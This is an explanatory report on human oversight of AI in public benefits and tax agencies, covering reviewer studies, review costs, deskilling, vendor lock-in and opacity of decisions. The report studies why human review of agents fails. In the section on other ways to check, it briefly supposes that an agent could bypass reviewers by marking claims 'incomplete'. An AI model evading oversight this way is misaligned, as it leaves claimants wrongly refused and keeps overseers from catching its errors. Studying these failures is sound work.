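Daniel Osei's name is on Hallam's refusal because her city promised that a person would review every claim, notice if the AI had made a mistake and, if so, overrule it.

To keep that promise, Osei needed time to read Hallam's forty pages, but he had 12 minutes. He needed evidence that had not passed through the agent, because the summary gave no sign that a letter was missing. He also needed to know the regulations well enough to see that a loan is not income, and he needed the authority to reject the agent's work. Finally, he had to be able to disagree without being penalized. If a manager counts closed files, an official who checks doubtful ones looks less productive, because checking a file takes longer than signing it.

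### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can get around such a rule by having an official sign each result. Another fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely.

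All these policies assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green concludes that most research suggests they cannot do so reliably. People follow bad advice and reject good advice, and an explanation can make them trust an algorithm more even when the algorithm is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. One reason people struggle is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction.

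Green also argues that the promise of review can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

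Green would make agencies prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the job. It would publish the results and its reasons for wanting the system, and the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve. Without good evidence, everyone should assume that the reviewers will not catch the errors.

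Much of the research Green cites concerns scores that predict what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge cannot look up. Reviewers may do better with factual errors in a file, because an official can look up, for example, whether Hallam's brother wrote a letter. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors. This is a reason to doubt his pessimism about some kinds of review, but it does not weaken his proposal, because an agency whose staff catch errors could show it in a trial. A small city might struggle to pay for a trial, but it could perhaps rely on another city's results if the software, staff and workload were similar.

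### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
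- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for the police and for migration and border authorities.

Article 14 deals more fully with what overseers can do than with whether they succeed. It sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer is aware enough of automation bias. A supplier might have met the awareness duty with training and an on-screen warning, but Osei would still have had 40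 files to close. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and so does too little about design and working context as causes of the bias.

The high-risk duties are not yet binding. EU lawmakers postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Process Excellence Network's *EU AI Act 2026*. Agencies could use the extra time to test their reviewers.

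### What happens when researchers test reviewers

In a 2023 paper, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested the common worry that officials obey the computer. They showed 605 people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The participants followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

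In a further experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits what one already believes. They did not find it among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

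The EU's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers stop an AI from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

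Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet these professionals often disagreed with the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. As with the judges who often overruled risk scores, frequent disagreement did not mean that they disagreed in the right cases. An agency therefore cannot show that its review works just by reporting a high override rate. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

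Review has worked better among experts who can examine the evidence themselves. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. By the trial's count, adopting the model's error made a pathologist less accurate in only 12 readings. Diagnoses improved with AI more often than they got worse.

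*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a less encouraging result in the same profession. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across an important threshold to the AI's side. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The experts had made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which Green lists as a promising safeguard.

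People often fail to use helpful advice from language models. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with their usual resources, though GPT-4 did well on its own. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and in a 2026 trial AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

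Benefits caseworkers have also gained from a chatbot. The technology company Nava ran a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hard questions about clients' eligibility. Those without the chatbot's suggestions got 49 per cent right. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that suggestions improved accuracy by an average of 40 per cent, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. This is a large benefit to a family that would otherwise have been told the wrong rule, but caseworkers who get about half of such questions wrong on their own are badly placed to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

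Checking an agent's work is harder still, because the reviewer sees a finished product and did none of the steps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden error. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

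Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers caught 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and about six where they missed it, but they probably spent some of the extra time fixing the code. Osei was in much the same position, though with a benefit file instead of a computer program.

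Better displays may not solve this. One of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgments were no more accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing the output alone does not reliably reveal errors. A supervisor might have seen the agent skip a handwritten page, but only if they were watching at that moment.

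Most of this evidence comes from experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight relies heavily on artificial tasks and has only begun to examine how people oversee AI at work. An official deciding a real family's case may take more care than a volunteer in an experiment, or less care after reviewing hundreds of files that week. Researchers still don't know how many agent errors officials catch in a working benefits office.

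### What review costs

Suppose an AI system prepares 1,000 benefit decisions a day and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. Officials review every case and catch 30 per cent of the errors, a somewhat smaller share than the programmers caught. They correct 15 of the 50 wrong decisions, and the other 35 still go out.

At four minutes a case, this review of 1,000 cases takes about 67 staff hours, a full day's work for more than eight officials. That works out to about four and a half hours of work for each error corrected.

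Reviewers can also change correct decisions to wrong ones. If they do this to 1 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, they add nine or ten errors, and review prevents only five or six on balance. If they do it to 2 per cent, they add 19, and the agency would make fewer mistakes without review. An agency that counts only the errors its reviewers catch could miss this.

### Too few people to review

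On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wanted agents to do the work and report back. He would let them run without a person only if they had minimal access, and if the agency had analysed its networks and had a strong system for managing risk.

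Rojas works on IT and spoke mostly about networks, so his remark is not evidence that the department will stop reviewing decisions about people. But an agency that cannot spare 67 hours a day faces the same problem. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because the person who hands it over is still responsible for what happens. He is right about responsibility, but the agency would still need enough people to do the reviewing.

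The Department of Veterans Affairs says a person still decides every disability claim, though it has fewer people to do so. At a hearing described in FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, Democratic Representative Nikki Budzinski criticised the loss of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. About 600,000 claims were pending, and 80 per cent of them were still at the evidence-gathering stage.

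Robert Orifici, the department's acting deputy chief information officer, answered that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that the tools only support that decision. This can be true even if the employee spends only four minutes on a summary. Budzinski also said that the department punishes staff who miss production targets and gives them tools that often produce incorrect information. If so, examiners lack the time to disagree with the software and risk a penalty if they do.

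The department's inspector general reported in April on 8,000 automated decisions or letters that left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. Such examiners could easily miss errors of this kind. The decisions and letters came from the pension and fiduciary service, so they do not contradict what Orifici said about disability claims.

AI could also ease the shortage. If an agent collected medical records reliably, examiners could use the time saved to read them. The department would have to keep the examiners and lower their targets, but the usual reason for buying such tools is to reduce staff.

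### Other ways to check

An agency with 67 hours a day for review can spend more time on some decisions than on others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 decisions are refusals, and 30 of the 50 errors are among them. The table compares four ways of checking. It assumes that reviewers with 20 minutes per decision catch 60 per cent of errors, a guess that an agency would have to test.

| Method | Staff time a day | Errors corrected a day | Main use |
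|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case for 4 minutes | 67 hours | 15 | Gives every case a brief check |
| Review only refusals, for 20 minutes each | 67 hours | 18 | Protects people who would lose a benefit |
| Audit 50 random cases for 40 minutes each | 33 hours | 2 or 3 at most | Measures how often the AI is wrong |
| Add 20 planted errors to the full review | 1.3 extra hours | None directly | Measures how often reviewers notice |

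Reviewing only refusals corrects just three more errors than briefly checking every case, but it helps the people with the most to lose. It leaves 12 people wrongly refused, compared with 21 under the brief check. However, all 20 wrong approvals go through, and some of the people wrongly approved may later have to repay money they have spent. For prescription renewals like Utah's, reviewing only approvals would probably be better. The agency also needs to count every closed or abandoned file as a refusal, because otherwise an agent could bypass the reviewers by marking a claim "incomplete".

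Random audits help few people directly, but an auditor can start from the original documents, without seeing the AI's answer, and take long enough to decide the case properly. After 20 working days the agency would have 1,000 audited cases. If the auditors found errors in 5 per cent of them, the true error rate would probably lie between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. They might also notice that handwritten letters kept disappearing, and the agency could then reopen every file with a handwritten page. Audits are less useful against an agent's more varied errors.

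One way to test reviewers is to plant errors, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A benefits agency could put invented files with known mistakes into the review queue and count how many of the mistakes its officials caught, which is the kind of evidence Green wants. The agency would have to remove the files before they affected anyone's payments.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden error. With so few cases, the size of the drop is uncertain. An agency should be careful about punishing officials who miss planted errors. If the whole office misses 70 per cent of them, the workload or the software is a more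 likely cause than carelessness.

A city could combine these methods within the same 67 hours by spending 50 hours on refusals, at 15 minutes each, and the other 17 on about 25 random audits. Extra time would have helped Osei only if he had used it to open what Hallam originally sent, or to phone her and ask about the 400.

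## What is lost when staff and agencies come to depend on AI?

Opening the letter from Hallam's brother would help her only if Osei still knew that loans are not income. After five years of signing summaries, he may have forgotten, and colleagues who joined after the agent arrived may never have learned it. Lord Briggs has a similar worry about judges who mostly review drafts. This loss of skill through reliance on a machine is called deskilling. Agencies can also become dependent on AI if they can no longer do the work themselves or judge what vendors sell them, and so can the public if people need an AI assistant to deal with their government.

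These problems do not always come together. Osei might know the regulations by heart while his city cannot afford to leave its vendor.

### Do people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it in only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues studied examinations done without it. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after, according to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

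The study was observational, so the decline may have other causes. The two groups of patients differed in sex and in the use of sedation. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the groups may also have differed in ways they did not measure. Nor did they report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much a doctor finds. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. It found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill.

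Critics also point out that two other measures showed no statistically significant fall, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is weaker for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20 per cent is nearly the same proportion as the drop in the main result, and the study may have been too small to confirm it. The other measure, the number of advanced adenomas, hardly changed, which is more reassuring.

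A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, while and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

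Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may fade once people go back to working unaided. But if a hospital's AI failed suddenly, its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

Short experiments outside medicine have had mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that researchers later removed without warning. Those who had used it then did worse and gave up sooner than the others. But in a trial with about 100 law students, those who had used AI to organise legal materials later wrote a better analysis without it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They may have understood the law better or just had better notes.

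Neither experiment provides much evidence about how relying on AI affects officials over several years. Nava's trial of benefits caseworkers doesn't either, because it did not test what they could do after relying on a chatbot.

The risk may be greatest for people who have never worked without AI. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* predicts that AI will strengthen doctors overall but warns that those early in their careers may fail to acquire essential skills. The evidence so far is mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

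An organisation may let skills fade even if it sees the danger. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that must decide how much to spend on keeping its staff able to check for errors. The better its automated checker, the less a skilled person adds while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In the paper's example, an organisation with a weaker checker catches 86.8 per cent of errors normally and 75.0 per cent when the checker first fails. With a stronger checker, the figures are 99.3 and 21.5 per cent. These figures come from a model, but they show why an agency cannot infer from good everyday results that its staff could cope if the checker failed.

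### How the US tax agency lost its experts

An agency can lose expertise for reasons other than AI. The IRS had 126 AI applications in use or development in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over the first half of 2025, the IRS lost many of the people who understood these applications, mainly because of the government's staff cuts.

The agency's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time. The team that oversees the agency's AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. A third team, which tested new ideas, lost half its staff and stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects.

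About 80 per cent of the AI applications involved outside contractors, so the IRS also needed people who could judge contracts. But its procurement office lost over 40 per cent of its staff between May and June. When the Treasury and the Department of Government Efficiency asked the IRS to justify individual contracts, officials had trouble answering some questions because the people who knew the technical details had left.

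Staff cuts can also make the AI worse. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer enforcement staff, the agency would do fewer audits and so might lack the data to retrain its models when tax law changed. An agency that replaces its auditors with a model may eventually have too few audits to retrain it.

The IRS had not worked out which AI skills it needed and had no plan to fill the gaps. One official said the Treasury and the IRS had to finish their strategic plans first. The IRS accepted GAO's recommendations, but in April 2026 GAO still listed all eight as open, with an update due in the autumn. GAO examined the agency's capacity, not taxpayers' cases, so its report does not show that anyone paid the wrong tax because of the gaps.

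### What it costs to leave a vendor

Lock-in means that a customer stays with a vendor because leaving costs too much. Suppose Hallam's city pays 200,000 a year for its agent and a rival offers an equally good one for 150,000. The city would have to pay these costs once to switch:

| Cost of switching | Amount |
|---|---|
| Convert old case files from the vendor's format | 120,000 |
| Keep the old agent running for three more months | 50,000 |
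| Train 60 officials for two days | 30,000 |
| Test the new agent | 20,000 |
| Total | 220,000 |

Over a three-year contract, the city would pay 600,000 to stay and 670,000 to leave. The vendor could raise its price to about 223,000 a year before leaving became cheaper.

A bad contract makes it harder to switch vendors, for example by letting the current vendor keep the agent's logs or charge for exporting files. Switching is also harder if the agency has lost the staff who could decide claims by hand during a difficult transition. Officials also learn how to phrase instructions for a particular model, and the same instructions may work less well with another one.

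In February 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, President Trump told most US agencies to stop using the company's AI immediately. He gave the Pentagon six months to remove technology already embedded in military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

When the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to stop using Claude, thousands of them had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, and some lost their work, an official told The Hill (*'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo*, 2026). ChatGPT and Gemini were still available. But an employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department, told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to use AI, and that the change would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts"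 (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*).

State Department officials moved the department's internal chatbot to an OpenAI model with older training data. The previous model's data ran to June 2025, while the new one's stopped at May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The switch meant losing the most recent 13 months of training data.

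Losing Claude barely affected other agencies. About 100 Treasury engineers switched easily to other coding tools, a spokesman told FedScoop (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*), and the government's personnel office had barely started using Claude. None of these accounts describes a benefit that went unpaid or a public service that stopped. The agencies had mostly used Claude to draft, summarise and write code, which staff can do in other ways for a while. An agent that processed benefit claims would have been much harder to remove in an afternoon.

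Agencies had paid very little to start using Anthropic's service, which the company offered to each of them for $1 a year. An agency cannot tell from that price how much it will cost to stop using the service.

### When people need AI to reach their government

People who struggle with official forms may gain a lot from AI. Propel makes an app for Americans who receive food benefits. About 200,000 of its 5 million monthly users have an interruption in their payments, usually while renewing their eligibility, according to Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*. Some are still entitled to the money but have missed a form or run into another problem with their case. Propel has been testing AI that helps them find and fix the problem, which could also shorten the queue for people who need to call an official.

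Many people already contact the government through chatbots and voice bots. GAO found that sessions with the IRS's bots rose from over 5 million in the 2024 tax season to nearly 25 million in 2025. However, a session does not necessarily solve the person's problem.

Agencies may come to design their services for people who have AI assistants. If most claimants have an assistant that completes a 30-page form in a minute, officials will hear fewer complaints about the form and have less reason to shorten it. A claimant without a smartphone, or one who does not want to give an AI her bank login, would still have to fill in all 30 pages, perhaps with fewer staff to ask for help. This is a prediction, but agencies can guard against this outcome now, at little cost, by keeping a telephone line and a counter open. They can also remove the need for an assistant by shortening the form or by enrolling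 people automatically, as with free school meals.

### When dependence becomes an accountability problem

Most dependence on tools is harmless. Pension offices stopped calculating payments by hand long ago, and pensioners would gain nothing if clerks kept practicing the arithmetic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that a large body of research on earlier technologies points against the worry that technology deskills workers.

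Refusing AI to protect skills can also hurt people. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of 101 physicians, doctors with AI gave better answers to clinical questions. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), AI made people faster and more accurate at reviewing requests for court judgments against debtors who had not responded.

In colonoscopy, a review of 44 trials found an adenoma detection rate of 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without it, although Zhou saw no benefit at her own hospital. Suppose AI adds eight percentage points when doctors use it, and relying on it lowers their detection rate by six points when they work without it, as in Poland. Patients as a group would still gain if AI was used in more than about 43 per cent of examinations.

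Dependence becomes an accountability problem when nobody can check the system, refuse it or replace it. If nobody in Hallam's city can decide a claim from the original documents, the city cannot tell its council how often the agent is wrong. If Priya Nair, the official responsible for the agent, cannot refuse an update, she can only explain the vendor's choices afterward. And if the city has no other way to process claims, the council cannot credibly threaten to shut the agent down, because households would stop getting help with their rent.

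A pension calculator passes these tests because an auditor can repeat the calculation and another program can do the same job. An AI agent could pass them too, but only if someone pays for the necessary staff and contract terms.

### Keeping the ability to work without AI

Some professions already require people to practise. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, according to Gan and Gan. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. In a study of 126 airline pilots, it was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was.

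Employers should set aside time for staff to practice working without AI, because leaving this to individuals is less reliable. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a clinic that uses AI to plan radiation treatment, where staff said they had become slower without it. One doctor there makes at least one plan a week unaided to maintain the skill, but a busy colleague could easily skip this.

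Osei could decide one claim a day from the original documents before seeing the agent's summary. If that took an hour, he would close 36 claims a day instead of 40. The city would lose a tenth of his output, but it could also audit the agent by comparing its answers on these claims with his.

A fallback drill tests whether the whole office can work without the agent. The city could switch off the agent for one team for a day and count how many claims the team decides and how many it gets wrong. The drill would also reveal practical problems, such as files that officials can open only through the vendor's software. It would delay some claims, so the city should exclude urgent cases.

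Planning to retrain people after a failure is not enough. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to work. An office that always needs the skill of ten good officials must therefore start with the skill of almost 14. During the failure, staff can catch more errors by treating more files as doubtful, but people with valid claims would then wait longer.

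To judge a vendor's product or negotiate a way out of a contract, a city needs more than practice and drills. It needs a few people of its own who can test an update, read the logs and insist on files that other software can open. Using several vendors' models also helps, as it did at the State Department, but someone still has to know whether the replacement works. A small city might pay more for these experts than for the agent, so cities that use the same agent could share a team. They would also have to protect the team from budget cuts, since the IRS lost much of its AI expertise in about five months.

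## Can people find out why a decision went against them?

An expert who works for the city can read its agent's logs, but Ruth Hallam has only a letter refusing her housing benefit. The letter lists her income as 1,900 a month, above the limit of 1,800. She cannot learn from it that an agent prepared her file, or that the agent left out her brother's letter confirming that 400 of the 1,900 was a loan.

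### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine ‘Thinks’* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell gives three reasons why computer systems are opaque. One is secrecy, when a company hides its methods from competitors or an agency hides them from people who might cheat. Another is lack of expertise, since most people could not read the code even if the agency published it. The last is the complexity of the model. Burrell's example is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might tell an 8 from a 3 by its closed loops, but the network combines hundreds of pixel values, and the patterns it learns do not match loops or anything else a person would name.

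These sources need different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose a secret formula, and an adviser can explain code to a claimant. Neither remedy helps much when a model's own engineers cannot follow it. The agency then has to test the model from outside or choose a simpler one, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check.

Hallam's problem does not quite fit any of these. The agent wrote its summary in plain English, and nobody hid it from Daniel Osei, the official who signed the refusal. He needed no knowledge of neural networks to find the mistake and could have done so by comparing the summary with what Hallam had sent, but nothing in the summary gave him a reason to check.

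Hallam might want to know four different things about the refusal:

| Her question | The answer in her case | Who could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI involved? | Yes, an agent prepared the file | The city |
| What evidence did it have? | Her bank statements, but not her brother's letter | Anyone with the original pages and the agent's log |
| How did it reach its output? | The new model often skips handwritten pages | The vendor, perhaps |
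| What legal reason supports the decision? | Income above the limit | Osei |

Her decision letter already gives the legal reason, which is wrong only because the income figure is wrong. Knowing what evidence the agent had would help her most, because she would see at once that the handwritten letter was missing. She does not need to know why the model skips handwriting, but the city does if it wants to protect other claimants.

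If she knew that AI was involved, she would at least have a reason to ask about the file, but public lists of AI systems are a poor way to find out. GAO found that 65 of the 126 AI uses the IRS listed in June 2025 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. The Treasury's public list included 61 IRS uses in early 2026 (FedScoop, *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*), while the IRS's own inventory had reached 225 by December 2025 (ExecutiveGov, *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, 2026). Even with a complete list, a taxpayer would not know whether the IRS had used a particular tool on her return.

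### The IRS agent that "builds a case"

The IRS already uses machine-learning models to flag unusual tax returns, which it then compares with other data to judge the risk of fraud or identity theft. Its new pilot covers the next stage, when the agency writes to the taxpayer and she replies. Jim Clifford, who directs the IRS's return integrity work, told FedScoop on 13 November 2026 that an AI agent would organise the correspondence, read and summarise the pages the taxpayer sent, and "build a case" for an employee to decide. He said a human would always make the judgments.

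That employee would start from a file the agent had put together. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, gives an invented example. The IRS holds a woman's return for identity checks. She replies that she has lived at a new address since March and sends her lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer as proof. The agent's summary amounts to "address documents provided". An employee with a queue of cases reads the summary and keeps the hold, and the woman receives a notice that her response did not resolve the concern.

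Even if the employer's letter was the document that mattered, nobody is likely to notice that it is missing from the summary. The employee does not know the letter exists, and a supervisor who checks the decision against the summary will find that they agree. The woman knows what she sent but assumes someone read it, so she may send the same pages again or give up.

Something similar happened with a simpler tool that the Department of Veterans Affairs introduced in December 2021. The software collected blood pressure readings from medical records and summarised them for staff, who made the final decision on each claim. The department's inspector general found that incomplete data had led to several wrong decisions, Fox News reported.

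Thornhill's example shows a risk in the pilot, not something the IRS is known to have done. Clifford's public description leaves several important points unknown:

- whether the employee receives the original pages or only the summary
- whether the IRS keeps the summary, the pages behind it and a note of which version of the tool produced it
- whether it tells taxpayers that it used an agent
- how it would detect an omission
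- whether the agent has handled any real taxpayer's reply yet

Clifford gave no date for wider use but said the IRS would extend the tool to other areas once tests showed it worked.

The agency has a good reason to try the pilot. In a related process that helps victims of identity theft, cases waited an average of 533 days for an employee to be free to start on them. That average comes from a sample of 114 cases closed in fiscal 2023, which the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed, according to Biometric Update's *IRS weighs AI triage for identity theft backlog nearing 257,000 cases*. An agent could read a reply on the day it arrived, and might read it more thoroughly than an employee in a hurry. A test of the pilot should therefore compare the agent's omissions with those of employees who work alone.

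The agency's record-keeping for its existing AI is somewhat concerning. ExecutiveGov reports that the same inspector general examined five high-impact uses of AI that help the IRS select its workload and found no documented impact assessment for two of them. The IRS agreed to complete its assessments by November 2026.

### Software that shapes the official reasons

Even when officials see all the evidence, software can limit the reasons they record. Examiners who make the first decision on a disability claim for the Social Security Administration must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It takes them through a five-step legal test in a series of screens with required fields, then produces the agency's official explanation. Judges who later review the claim rely on that explanation.

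Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that such a program can make policy without public notice. If it offers no practical way to record a lawful line of reasoning, that reasoning will not appear in the explanation. A judge then cannot tell whether the examiner rejected the argument or the software had no place to enter it. Hallam would have this problem if the city's form had boxes for declared and undeclared income but none for loans.

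Talbert's main example is a change to eCAT that stopped examiners from inadvertently using Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The agency changed the software but not the regulation. The rule concerns people who can still do heavy work, and it generally leads to a finding that they are not disabled, so the change may well have prevented wrongful refusals. Required fields can also help claimants, because they keep examiners from skipping steps. The example shows that software can change how officials apply a rule, but it does not show that eCAT has harmed anyone.

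Talbert's stronger example comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make about detained people. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Talbert would require public consultation for major changes to mandatory software that limit officials' lawful reasoning and shape the record that courts review, but not for every change to a form.

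The Department of Veterans Affairs has had a different problem, with letters that left out facts in the recipient's favour. Its software can grant a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The software reads documents such as death certificates and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets all the rules, the software approves it and writes the letter without human involvement. Otherwise, it passes the claim to staff. This is automation, but not the kind of AI that learns from data.

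Federal law requires each notice to summarise the evidence and state any "favourable findings", such as a finding that the veteran's death was connected to service. These findings bind officials who review the claim later, unless there was a clear and unmistakable error. A widow who knew about such a finding could cite it if the department later questioned her payments.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 automated approvals from September 2023 to August 2024. None of the 160 decisions listed the evidence as required, and most mentioned only the death certificate. In 145 cases the letter left out the favourable findings and usually referred the survivor to a general attachment about the law. The inspector general estimated that at least 7,000 letters had this fault. Most of the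 approvals were correct, but the letters did not fully explain to survivors why their claims had been approved.

An analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, and the department closed the report that month without changing anything. Its quality reviews checked whether the software had reached the right result but not whether the letter met the legal requirements. The department maintains that its automated decisions comply with the law, although its staff agreed with the findings in 2025. It planned to improve the letters by 31 October 2026. In the meantime, it responded to another fault, the lack of a detailed narrative, by removing the requirement for one from its manual.

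### Explaining what would have changed the result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposes telling a person what small change in the facts would have led to a different result. This kind of explanation does not describe how the model works internally.

Suppose Hallam's city investigates anyone whose fraud score is above 70, and calculates the score like this:

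score = 10 + 6 × irregular deposits + 12 × changes of address

Hallam has had eight irregular deposits and two changes of address, so she scores 10 + 48 + 24 = 82. With six deposits she would have scored 70 and would not have been investigated. The city can tell her this without publishing the formula. It could do the same with a model too complex to write down, by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the model.

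But her score would also have dropped to 70 if she had changed address once instead of twice. Both explanations are true, and the city can choose to give her the less embarrassing one. She cannot act on either, since she cannot undo a move. She also cannot learn from them whether the city should treat people who move as suspicious.

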